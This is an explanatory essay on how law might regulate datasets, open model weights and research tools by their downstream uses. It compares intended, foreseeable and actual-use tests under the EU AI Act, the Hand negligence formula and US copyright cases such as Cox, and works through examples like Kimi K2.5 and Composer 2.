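# Regulating Datasets, Open Model Weights and Research Tools by Their Downstream Uses

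## Datasets, model weights and research tools: what is being regulated

An artificial intelligence (AI) product usually passes through several organisations before anyone uses it. One gathers text or images, another trains a model on them, and others adapt the model to a particular job and sell the result. This network is called the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines an organisation as upstream of another when it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work; the recipient is downstream. The paper's survey started with 36 large model developers and used more than 13,000 public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations, linked by supply, investment, partnership and competition. It omits private deals, so the real network is larger.

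Datasets, model weights and research tools are upstream artifacts, meaning that others build on them before anything reaches an end user. Their makers seldom control what others do with them, and often do not know. When a downstream use is harmful, lawmakers have to decide whether the maker's duties should depend on the use the maker intended, the use the maker could have foreseen, or the use that actually took place.

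### The artifacts

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as web pages, labelled photographs or patient records, on which a developer trains or tests a model. During training, a program repeatedly has the model predict part of an example, such as the next word of a sentence, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. A finished model is a file of weights plus code for running it, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help. Open weights are weights that a developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify.

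Developers often publish a model's weights but not its training data. The Institute of Foundation Models' *K2-Horizon* (2026) is an exception. The institute, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, released six language models together with 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 repositories of code. The weights are much smaller than the data, at 758 gigabytes for the largest model and 2.2 gigabytes for the smallest, which the institute designed for phones. The models and most of the data carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and alter them, including commercially.

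"Research tool" is a looser term that covers software, models and methods that scientists or engineers use to make discoveries or designs. A protein-design model, for example, proposes sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that should fold into a chosen shape or bind to a chosen target. A drug company can use one to look for medicines, but a poisoner could try to use it to look for toxins. A vulnerability scanner checks computers for known security flaws, which can help administrators repair them or intruders exploit them. Things with both legitimate and seriously harmful uses are called dual-use. The categories overlap. A protein-design model is itself a set of weights, and whether a statute about "models" covers it depends on how the statute defines the term.

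### One model, from data to product

*AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes the usual process, in which a general "base" model is trained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrower one to make a specialised tool. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general language model on hospital records to make an app that summarises doctors' appointments. Composer 2, a coding model that the company Cursor launched in March 2026, is a real example of this process.

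Any such chain starts with the suppliers of data. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, give the examples of Common Crawl, which archives web pages for others to reuse, and Scale AI, which sells labelled data. Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup backed by Alibaba and Tencent, trained the base model, Kimi K2.5. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry records no training code in Moonshot's public repository, but the K2-Horizon documentation gives an idea of what training at this scale involves. The institute's largest model first learned to predict text from 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which used most of the computing power. It then trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training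 favours whatever worked. A final round of training on demonstrations targeted the remaining weaknesses.

In January 2026 Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K2.5 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. The model's listing there has shown 5.35 million downloads. Moonshot also runs the model for customers through its own app and through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model on the provider's computers. Other companies host it too, including NVIDIA, whose page for the model adds NVIDIA's own terms of use and a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it.

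Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 as its base model after comparing candidates on its own tests. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued training the model on data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions. Fireworks AI, a hosting company, ran the model during the reinforcement learning. After every training step, Cursor uploaded only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes for a model with about a trillion parameters, and computer clusters in the United States and Europe rebuilt the full model from them. The measured improvement over the base model depends on the test. On Cursor's own benchmark, the score rose from 36.0 to 61.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repair, it rose from 65.1 to 73.7 when Cursor tested both models, but Moonshot, Kimi K2.5's developer, reported 73.0 for the base model.

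Cursor then offered Composer 2 to users of its code editor without mentioning Moonshot in the launch announcement. According to VentureBeat, an outside developer discovered the link to Moonshot within hours by intercepting the editor's traffic and reading the model's name in it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot did not object. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it described Cursor's access through Fireworks AI as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

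No one in this chain could see all of it. Users of the editor did not know whose model they were using, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes such limited visibility as common. Moonshot had a commercial partnership with Cursor but no comparable relationship with most of the people who had simply downloaded the file. Roles in the chain can also change. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor is training new models from scratch, which would make it a developer of base models too.

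Some developers keep their model weights private and sell only access to the model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two sellers of AI legal assistants that fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data, using computing infrastructure that OpenAI also supplied. Because the weights stay on the provider's machines, the provider can monitor how customers use the model and close their accounts, which a developer cannot do once others are running copies of its published weights.

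### Why ordinary product rules fit badly

Product law developed around goods like kettles and cars, which a manufacturer makes for a purpose, sells in countable numbers, and can recall if they prove dangerous. Little of this is true of published datasets or open model weights.

The thing being regulated often has no single purpose. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, compare older AI systems built for one task with general-purpose models. The developer of a credit-scoring system knows its purpose and usually works with the customer who will deploy it, so both can list what might go wrong. A general-purpose model may write children's stories, draft legal documents or produce computer code, each with its own risks, such as unsuitable content, invented citations or security holes. These applications mostly share technical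 features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are poor guides to harm. Fine-tuning further separates development from use, because the person doing it may not know how the original developer built the model, and the original developer may not know it is happening.

Regulation is also difficult because data and weights are easy to copy. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide to AI legislation, contrast data and algorithms with computer chips. A chip performs a finite number of operations, and while one user occupies it nobody else can. The chip trade also has chokepoints, stages with so few suppliers that a rule applied there covers most of the trade. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that leading chip factories use, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates about 90 per cent of advanced chips. Weights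 have a comparable chokepoint only until they are published, after which anyone who downloads them can pass on perfect copies at almost no cost. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung put the number of models on Hugging Face at more than 900,000, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones.

Those modifications can defeat rules that bind only the original developer because, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung point out, a downstream developer can make a model more capable or weaken its safety features. They also make it harder to assign liability. Under the American component parts doctrine, the supplier of a part is liable for harm from the finished product only if the part was itself defective, if fitting it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in fitting it. Courts can apply this test to a brake pad because an expert can take it out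 of the car and inspect it. Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves no separate part to inspect because it alters the original weights, so a court would have to reconstruct who changed what. With Composer 2, it would have to separate Moonshot's contribution to a faulty answer from Cursor's. The EU's AI Act deals with part of the problem by treating a deployer who substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, as its provider, with a provider's duties.

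Finally, a regulator can recall a model by ordering a company to destroy it, if the company holds the only copies. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-app company that had trained algorithms on photographs it obtained deceptively. The same order against a developer of open weights would remove the official download page but not the copies that others had already downloaded.

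These difficulties are more severe for some artifacts than for others. For a model behind an API, copying and recall are much smaller problems, and the main remaining difficulty is the variety of uses. Open weights and published datasets present all of them at once.

### What triggers a rule, and when

Some rules apply because of what an item is. Under a list-based control, officials describe items by their technical features, and anything that fits a description needs a licence or is banned. Other rules depend on who makes or supplies the item. California's 2025 frontier-AI statute, SB 53, places its heaviest duties on developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million, and the AI Act assigns separate duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors. A third kind of rule depends on use. An end-use control applies to an item because of what it will be used for,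 or by whom, whether or not the item is on a list. Illinois, for example, has banned AI therapy chatbots, but the underlying models remain lawful for other work.

Lists are easy to check and, for the same reason, easy to design around. Wang and colleagues point out that European legislation on genetically modified crops covers plants altered with recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations and got commercially desirable traits without coming under the legislation. A threshold on the computing power used in training has a similar weakness, because it would miss a cheap disinformation bot and could catch a harmless climate model. Use-based rules avoid this. Curl and Rozenshtein note that such rules can be aimed precisely but require monitoring of use, which is hard at scale and often falls to firms with little money or incentive to do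 it. Whether the law should focus on models or uses is itself disputed.

Lawmakers can also choose when to intervene. Licensing and pre-release testing apply before harm occurs, while takedown orders and incident reports come after it. Liability does some of both, since it compensates victims and the prospect of paying makes firms careful. Curl and Rozenshtein favour prevention where harm is fast or irreversible, but warn that it requires predicting harms and so tends to be overbroad. Waiting lets lawmakers learn from what has gone wrong, but people are harmed in the meantime, and a lawsuit needs a defendant whom a court can identify, summon and make pay. A court may be unable to do any of these with an anonymous person who has downloaded a model. Regulation of open weights therefore depends heavily on the period before publication, when the developer can still test the model, change it or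 decide not to release it, and when nobody has yet used it.

Three established bodies of law already deal with things that are useful to most people and dangerous in a few hands.

Export control requires a licence before certain goods, software or technical information go abroad. The American version has a list of controlled items, along with end-use controls that cover unlisted items when the exporter knows they are meant for a forbidden purpose, such as a weapons programme. Export control is a candidate model for AI because it already covers intangible items as well as hardware, and because it has detailed rules on what a supplier must find out about a buyer.

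Research oversight is most developed in the life sciences. Before an experiment, scientists, their institutions and their funders judge whether its results could readily be used to cause serious harm, and if so, they restrict or redesign the work. This approach is a candidate for regulating open weights because research produces knowledge, and nobody can take back knowledge or open weights after publication.

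Precursor regulation requires sellers of certain chemicals to check their customers, keep records and report suspicious orders. Industry uses these chemicals lawfully in large quantities, but makers of illegal drugs or explosives also need them. This approach is a candidate for regulating datasets and models because nearly all of the chemical trade is legitimate, as is nearly all use of a popular dataset or model, so the rules have to identify the rare bad transaction and let the rest go through.

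## Intended, foreseeable and actual use: three tests

Exporters, laboratory reviewers and chemical sellers all have to judge how somebody will use something, but the answer depends on whether intended, foreseeable or actual use counts. The same maker can be innocent under a law based on intended use and liable under one based on foreseeable or actual use.

In a hypothetical case, a university laboratory publishes the weights of a model that copies a voice from a short recording, and describes it as an aid for patients who are losing their speech. Two years later, a gang uses it to phone pensioners in the voices of their grandchildren and ask for money. The intended use is medical. Fraud is foreseeable from the start, because telephone impersonation is an old trick and a convincing voice obviously helps. The actual use is medical for most people and fraudulent for the gang.

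### Whose conduct, when, and on what evidence

An intended-use test depends on the maker's aim when supplying the item. Courts infer that aim from advertisements, instructions, licence terms, internal messages and the design, especially whether the item has any serious lawful function. Later use matters only as evidence of what the maker wanted. If the laboratory had posted a demonstration of its model getting past a bank's voice check, the gang's fraud would look much more like something the laboratory intended.

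A supplier can pass this test even if it knows that customers misuse its product. Cox Communications, an American internet provider, received more than 163,000 notices of copyright infringement by its customers over two years, according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026). Record companies sued and won a billion-dollar verdict. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for Cox, though two justices joined only in the result, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Under the majority's rule, a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it actively encouraged it or sold a service with no substantial lawful use. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* quotes the Court's view that "mere knowledge that a service will be used to infringe" does not establish intent. According to Ochoa's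 *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the majority seemingly rejected an older standard under which knowledge plus a material contribution sufficed. The ruling concerns copyright, and courts dealing with fraud or physical injury need not follow it.

A foreseeable-use test depends on what a reasonable person in the maker's position would have foreseen, given the information that the maker had or should have gathered by the time of supply. A laboratory that never thought about fraud can therefore fail it. The evidence includes test results, the record of misuse of similar artifacts, complaints, and expert warnings. Because any fraud looks obvious in hindsight, a court has to reconstruct what was knowable on the day of release. For AI models, that day may be too early to judge which uses are foreseeable. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based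 Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a system's capabilities depend partly on the software and hardware around the model and on the computing power used to run it. Downstream users of open weights choose all of these, and can improve them long after release.

An actual-use test depends on what a user did, and a court applies it afterwards using ordinary evidence such as logs, messages, outputs and victims' testimony. The rule usually binds the user, and often it already exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are illegal whether or not anyone uses AI for them. A legislature could also hold the maker strictly liable for whatever users do, however careful the maker was, which would cover even misuses that nobody could have predicted. A milder rule would not hold the maker liable for past misuse but would require it to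 respond once it learns of the misuse.

Other laws combine these elements. American export law depends on a supplier's "knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability. Research overseers judge an experiment by its likely results before anyone runs it.

### The EU AI Act's two definitions

The AI Act draws the most explicit legal contrast between intended and foreseeable use. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider means it to have. This covers the setting and the conditions in which people are supposed to use it, as the provider describes them in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The intended purpose therefore depends on what the provider has stated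 in these materials, and excludes both unstated intentions and popular uses that the provider never mentions.

That gives providers a reason to describe their products narrowly. The Act's heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on intended purpose, and a company might hope to avoid it by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would largely prevent this. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote it. In effect, the foreseeability of a use would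 count as evidence that the provider intended it. The guidelines are not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final version.

"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. It covers careless use, malicious use and accidental interactions between systems. It does not cover harm from using a system as directed. If an employer follows a hiring tool's manual and the tool rejects qualified women, nobody has misused it. The definition sets no minimum probability, since "may result" covers both rare and common misuse. Article 3 addresses probability in its definition of "risk", which combines the probability of harm with its severity.

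Both definitions apply to AI systems, and neither a dataset nor a file of weights is an AI system on its own. The Act calls a broadly capable set of weights a "general-purpose AI model". For the most advanced of these models, it adds the concept of "systemic risk", which covers their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health and safety. Their developers have to consider foreseeable harm even though the models have no intended purpose in the Act's sense.

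Because the Act treats whoever changes a system's purpose as its provider, a company might take on a provider's duties without realising it. A lawyer at William Fry calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb". CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of an employee who screens CVs with Copilot, Microsoft's general assistant, although Microsoft has forbidden that use.

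One recent prohibition uses all three tests. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added to the AI Act a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. A provider breaks the ban if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification. For deployers, the organisations and people who use a system, the test is actual use, but they break the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of making such material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes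 people using AI for personal, non-professional ends, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home would have to be dealt with under other law.

Because of the word "reproducible", a provider is not liable for a single freak image, and under the safeguards condition a foreseeable misuse does not by itself make a product illegal. The preamble lists possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection. Under the preamble, the corrections that are reasonable after a reported misuse also depend partly on how the provider distributes its system, for example as an open-source release. For open weights, much will depend on whether retraining a model to remove its safeguards counts as significant technical modification.

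### Expecting a misuse and expecting a misuser

Foreseeability is generic when a seller can expect that some user will do harm, and specific when the seller can expect a particular misuse by a particular person. A shop that sells kitchen knives for thirty years can be confident that somebody will eventually hurt someone with one, but the only complete precaution is to stop selling knives. If a customer is shouting threats about his neighbour, the shopkeeper can foresee a specific misuse and refuse that one sale.

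A maker can sometimes predict the kind of misuse but not who will commit it, and that can be enough to choose a safeguard. The voice laboratory could not have named the gang, but it could have predicted impersonation and built an inaudible marker into every recording its model produced. A vague expectation that someone would do something bad would not have suggested this measure.

Cox had specific information, since it responded to the notices by warning and suspending customers and closing some accounts. This did not affect the outcome because the Court was looking for intent, but it would have mattered a great deal under a foreseeability test.

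Generic foreseeability is a poor test by itself because some misuse becomes almost certain once enough people use an artifact. Suppose that 1,000,000 people download an artifact and that each independently has a 1-in-100,000 chance of misusing it. The expected number of misuses is 10, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 99.995 per cent. Misuse becomes more likely than not at around 69,000 downloads. A law that made makers liable whenever they could foresee some misuse would cover every sufficiently popular artifact, including spreadsheets and chemistry textbooks, but might miss an obscure artifact whose users were much more likely to misuse it.

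If the maker instead gives the artifact to only 1,000 vetted users with the same individual rate of misuse, the expected number of misuses falls to 0.01 and the chance of any misuse to about 1 per cent. This reduction comes entirely from having fewer users. If the vetting also turned away nine in ten would-be misusers, the chance would fall to about 0.1 per cent.

In practice, one person may download a file many times or pass it to friends, and misusers learn from one another, so misuse comes in clusters. Clustering leaves the expected number at ten but makes a release with no misuse more likely than the formula implies. Even after accounting for clustering, the bare test treats ten petty frauds and ten mass poisonings alike.

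### Weighing harm against precautions

American negligence law takes the severity of harm into account through a well-known formula, which Judge Learned Hand (1947) set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose from a Manhattan pier, hit a tanker's propeller and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to avert.

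Part of Hand's reasoning bears directly on upstream artifacts. The men who moved the barges that day worked for other companies, and Hand held that their carelessness was reasonably to be expected in a crowded wartime harbour. The owner therefore had to allow for other people's foreseeable failings. Hand required someone aboard only during working hours, writing that an attendant has to go ashore sometimes and that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

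The expected loss from a published artifact is the number of users (N) times the chance that each misuses it (p) times the loss from each misuse (L). But some misusers could have done the same harm with something else, so denying them this artifact would not have prevented it. If s is the share of misusers with a ready substitute, the expected added loss is N × p × (1 − s) × L. This is a simple version of marginal risk, the harm an artifact adds beyond what people can already do without it. In practice, s is difficult to measure.

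Suppose eight in ten misusers have a substitute. The table compares a misuse that costs its victims $200,000, such as a series of frauds, with one that costs $50 million, such as an attack that closes a hospital network.

| Release | Expected misuses | Misusers without a substitute | Added loss at $200,000 each | Added loss at $50 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 open downloads | 10 | 2 | $400,000 | $100 million |
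| 1,000 vetted users | 0.01 | 0.002 | $400 | $100,000 |

Suppose the maker could spend $300,000 on safety work that would prevent half of these misuses. For the frauds, the work would avert $200,000 of added loss, so the maker may skip it under the Hand formula. Without the adjustment for substitutes, the work would appear to avert $1 million, and skipping it would be negligent. The adjustment hardly matters for the hospital attacks, because the work would avert $50 million.

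Vetting can be assessed in the same way, except that most of its burden falls on the lawful users it shuts out. Cutting a million users to a thousand averts about $399,600 of added fraud and excludes 999,000 people, which is 40 cents of fraud averted per person excluded. If the average excluded user would have got more than 40 cents of value from the artifact, vetting costs more than it saves. For the hospital attacks, the break-even value is about $100 a user. Some free software is worth that much to its users, but much of it is not, and a responsible maker would have to find out whether theirs is.

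The weakness of this calculation is that nobody knows p, the rate of misuse, for a new artifact, and a tenfold error in p changes every loss in the table tenfold. Lawyers have also objected to the formula itself. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* criticises its treatment of harm to third parties. In the fraud example, the maker may lawfully leave $400,000 of added loss with people who never downloaded anything. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* objects to adding up small burdens across many people. It would instead compare individuals in pairs, starting with the person who bears the highest burden and the person who faces the highest expected loss. A cost of forty cents to each of a million users would then not outweigh a serious danger to one identifiable woman whose former partner wants the tool. This method is less helpful where many strangers each face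 a tiny risk, as with most fraud, because none of them individually has a strong claim.

### A scanner, a face dataset and an open model

Suppose one honest maker publishes a vulnerability scanner, another a set of face photographs and a third a general open-weight model. All three would pass a test of the maker's intention, as in the Cox ruling, and fail a test of generic foreseeability. A court can distinguish between them only if it also considers severity, substitutes and the precautions available.

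The scanner does well. The flaws it finds are already public, and an attacker denied this scanner can use another, so s is close to 1. Few precautions would stop intruders without also hampering administrators. The verdict changes if a customer asks the maker to help hide scans of a hospital's network, because the maker then has specific foresight and can take the easy precaution of refusing. Under an actual-use test, the intruder is liable, and the maker is liable only if the legislature has chosen strict liability. The AI Act's definitions may not apply, because an AI system under the Act must infer how to generate its outputs, and a program that only checks computers against a fixed list of flaws does not.

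The face dataset is harder to defend than its research purpose suggests. Suppose its makers collected half a million photographs from websites, without asking anyone, to help test face-recognition software. They could not have known who would misuse the data, but the likely misuses are easy to list, because almost everything people build from such data recognises, classifies or imitates faces. Tracking people without their consent is among the most likely. The people most exposed include those in the photographs, whom the makers could in principle have contacted. Asking for their consent or requiring users to apply for access would have been an obvious precaution. Pairwise comparison strengthens the case against the makers, because each person pictured bears an individual risk.

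An actual-use test could let the makers of a face dataset avoid responsibility for years. A company can train a model on the photographs, delete them and sell only the model, leaving little evidence to connect a wrongful identification with the dataset. The legal status of the data may also change. The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data resulting from specific technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics, so photographs that were not biometric data when published could yield biometric data when a downstream company measures the faces.

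The open-weight model is the hardest to judge. Its developer allows any lawful use. In the Cox case, a wide range of lawful uses protected the supplier, but under the Commission's draft guidelines it would count against a provider once the model is part of an AI system. High-risk uses would then fall within the intended purpose unless the provider had consistently excluded them. People can commit fraud or send spam with many other tools, so the developer might reasonably skip expensive precautions against those uses. If the model could give substantial help with a biological weapon, the potential loss (L) would be so large that even a very small probability (p) could justify holding back the weights.

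Evidence for either conclusion is hard to get. Wang and colleagues point out that evaluators can test a single-purpose system on examples of its job with known right answers. A general model has no single job, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, and the results are often a weak guide to performance on real tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that regulation should focus on particular uses and their effects. An actual-use rule does this without requiring developers to predict every application, but it comes too late to prevent an attack with a biological weapon.

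## Whether a supplier should answer for what others do

Few people doubt that the gang in the voice-cloning example should answer for its frauds, but people disagree about whether the laboratory that published the model should too. The argument for putting a legal duty on such a supplier has four premises: the supplier makes the harm possible, it could foresee the harm, it can prevent the harm more easily than anyone later in the chain, and the burden of the duty is smaller than the harm avoided. The argument fails for any artifact for which one of these premises is false.

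### Four premises and their objections

Suppliers often make harm possible, but this proves little about whether they should answer for it, since a telephone company also makes a gang's calls possible. The usual objection to holding suppliers responsible is that someone else freely chose to do the harm. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, compares the creator of a model to the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor, who cannot ensure that nobody ever uses the product for harm.

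The criminal deserves most of the blame because he chose freely, but someone else can be to blame too. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web-publishing project Drupal, points out in *Responsibility follows control* (2026), on his site dri.es, that in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar's liability does not make the customer less guilty. Buytaert thinks people should answer for the decisions they control. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, and the project is not responsible merely because the site uses its code. But when somebody reports a security hole, Drupal's security team decides when to publish the fix and warn site owners, and it is responsible for that decision. By the same reasoning, the voice laboratory would answer for a careless release, but not merely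 because a gang used its model.

Suppliers also object that they cannot foresee harm because they cannot see how their work is used. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues against certifying AI systems in advance on similar grounds, since a certifier would have to predict what a system might do with every tool, including tools that do not exist yet. That is a good argument against a duty to anticipate everything, but a duty on the voice laboratory to guard against impersonation requires predicting only one misuse. The commentary proposes continuous evaluation in real use instead. This suits a company that runs its model for customers, but a publisher of weights cannot watch other people's copies, so its duty has to concern what it knew, or could have found out, before release.

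The third premise is about cost. Law and economics scholars call the party who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider", and would generally place the duty on that party. Suppliers often seem to be that party because they can take a precaution once for everybody. If the voice laboratory builds an inaudible marker into its model's recordings, every app that uses the unmodified model produces marked recordings. Otherwise, each app maker has to invent its own marker, and banks have to learn to detect them all.

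Other precautions are easy only for people further down the chain. Buytaert's example is a coding agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on a computer. The model may produce a dangerous database command, but whether the command runs depends on the permissions that the agent's builders and users have set. Moonshot could not have set those permissions for Cursor's customers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. The third premise therefore has to be tested separately for each precaution. Developers are the obvious people to test a model before release, and product builders to decide which actions need a human's approval.

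Misusers can also remove some of a supplier's precautions. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, accepts that removing an open model's safeguards sometimes takes only minutes. But he argues that people can also remove them from closed models by fine-tuning, and that being able to remove safeguards is a poor reason for never installing them. This is convincing for ordinary users, who mostly leave safeguards alone, but much less so for determined criminals, whom a few minutes' work will not deter.

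The fourth premise is that the duty costs less than the harm it avoids. The objection is that lawful users bear the cost, and a supplier who gives an artifact away is badly placed to weigh that cost against the harm. In the earlier fraud example, open release to a million people caused $400,000 of added loss. Suppose the average lawful user gets $5 of value from the artifact. The release is then worth about $5 million to its users, or $4.6 million after subtracting the frauds. But a publisher who must pay for all the fraud and has no income from the release will probably not publish. In the hospital example the added loss was $100 million, so not publishing would be the right decision, but full liability for downstream harm would stop both releases.

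A company that sells its product can add the expected cost of lawsuits to the price, but a publisher that gives its work away cannot. Howard predicted that liability would leave general-purpose tools to big businesses with well-funded legal teams. A duty to take named precautions, such as running a particular test, avoids much of this problem because the publisher can work out the cost beforehand.

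Restrictions also burden lawful users for no benefit if misusers can get the same thing elsewhere. Developer A may argue that criminals would switch to developer B's model, and B may argue the same about A. Both can be right, but a duty on both might still work. The objection is strong against a rule that binds one supplier, but its strength against a general rule depends on how many suppliers are beyond the law's reach. If five organisations publish comparable models and the law binds four, most serious misusers will move to the fifth.

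MacCarthy answers that someone who wants a banned model has to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud company's servers, and that American law can reach both. He would deal with offshore suppliers through international cooperation, particularly with China. His argument is stronger for very large models than for small ones. A 758-gigabyte model needs expensive computers, which users usually have to rent, but a 2.2-gigabyte model runs on a phone and fits on a memory stick.

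Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than move it to another country. He wrote in July 2026 that he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that made catastrophic harm that much easier, though he thought one would eventually appear.

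### Regulating only uses

Many people in the AI industry think the law should leave suppliers alone and deal with harmful uses. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, a February 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, takes this position. a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI startups, compares models to hammers, since the law punishes people who attack others with hammers but has no separate regime for making them. The firm adds that rules about a model's mathematics burden small companies without changing a criminal's liability for fraud. Howard would focus regulation on high-risk applications in fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

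There are good reasons to regulate users rather than suppliers. Laws against fraud and violence already exist, courts know how to apply them, and a rule about hospital software does not affect hobbyists. The International Center for Law & Economics reviewed American state bills on AI and found that most do not regulate how developers build it, which suggests that state legislators agree. Comparing AI to a hammer is convenient, but Buytaert prefers to compare it to cars, where the government sets safety standards for manufacturers and separately licenses drivers, because a reckless driver and a badly made car are different problems. Punishing users also does little when they are anonymous or when the harm is too large for any punishment to make up for it.

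A less obvious criticism is that use-based rules can be more burdensome than rules for developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their case against use-based regulation by arguing that a rule about using AI in hiring or lending falls on every employer and lender that adopts the technology, and that compliance costs deter some of them from adopting it at all, which also hurts developers. Their examples are the EU's AI Act and the American state bills that resemble it. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, an earlier post in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes a thesis that use-only regulation "often results in a far broader regulatory scope".

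Ball and Ramakrishnan also oppose rules triggered by a model's technical properties. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released the first version of o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to extra computing time spent on each answer. The bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding.

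They propose regulating the company. The statute would cover a developer if, for example, its yearly spending on AI research passed a threshold, and regulators would look at its procedures as a whole, including security against its own staff. Financial and insurance regulation already works roughly this way. In 2025, they counted only five to ten firms developing such systems in the United States. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, similarly wants policy aimed at the organisations building models and at whoever controls data, computing power and models, rather than at outputs. Ball now works for OpenAI, which such a statute would presumably cover.

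Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is a more practical way than either alternative to supervise the few companies that might build something catastrophic, but it would do little about most upstream artifacts. It leaves out narrow systems, such as face recognition, and a spending threshold would miss the university's voice model, the face dataset and a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's weights. People harmed by those artifacts would still have to go to court.

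### What American courts have required

The person who did the harm is often too poor, too far away or too hard to identify to be worth suing, so victims sue the supplier. Over four decades, plaintiffs won only one of five Supreme Court cases against suppliers who knew, in some sense, that customers were breaking the law.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued over the Betamax video recorder, which customers could use to copy and sell television programmes. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in the Cox case, Sony had "constructive knowledge", meaning that it should have known some customers would copy unlawfully. That was not enough to make Sony liable, because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. A lower court had thought infringement was the recorder's most conspicuous or major use, but the Supreme Court based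 its decision on the lawful uses the recorder was capable of.

The defendants in *Grokster* (2005) distributed file-sharing software that had some lawful uses, but people used it to infringe copyright on a massive scale. The Court held that a jury could find the companies liable because the evidence showed much more than knowledge of the infringement. They had marketed the software as a tool for infringement, courted users of earlier infringing services, built no filters, and made more money the more people used it. The Court added that the lack of filters alone would not have been enough. Equivalent evidence against a publisher of model weights would be in its launch announcements, demonstrations and internal messages. Some criminal offences go further and cover tools designed for a harmful purpose.

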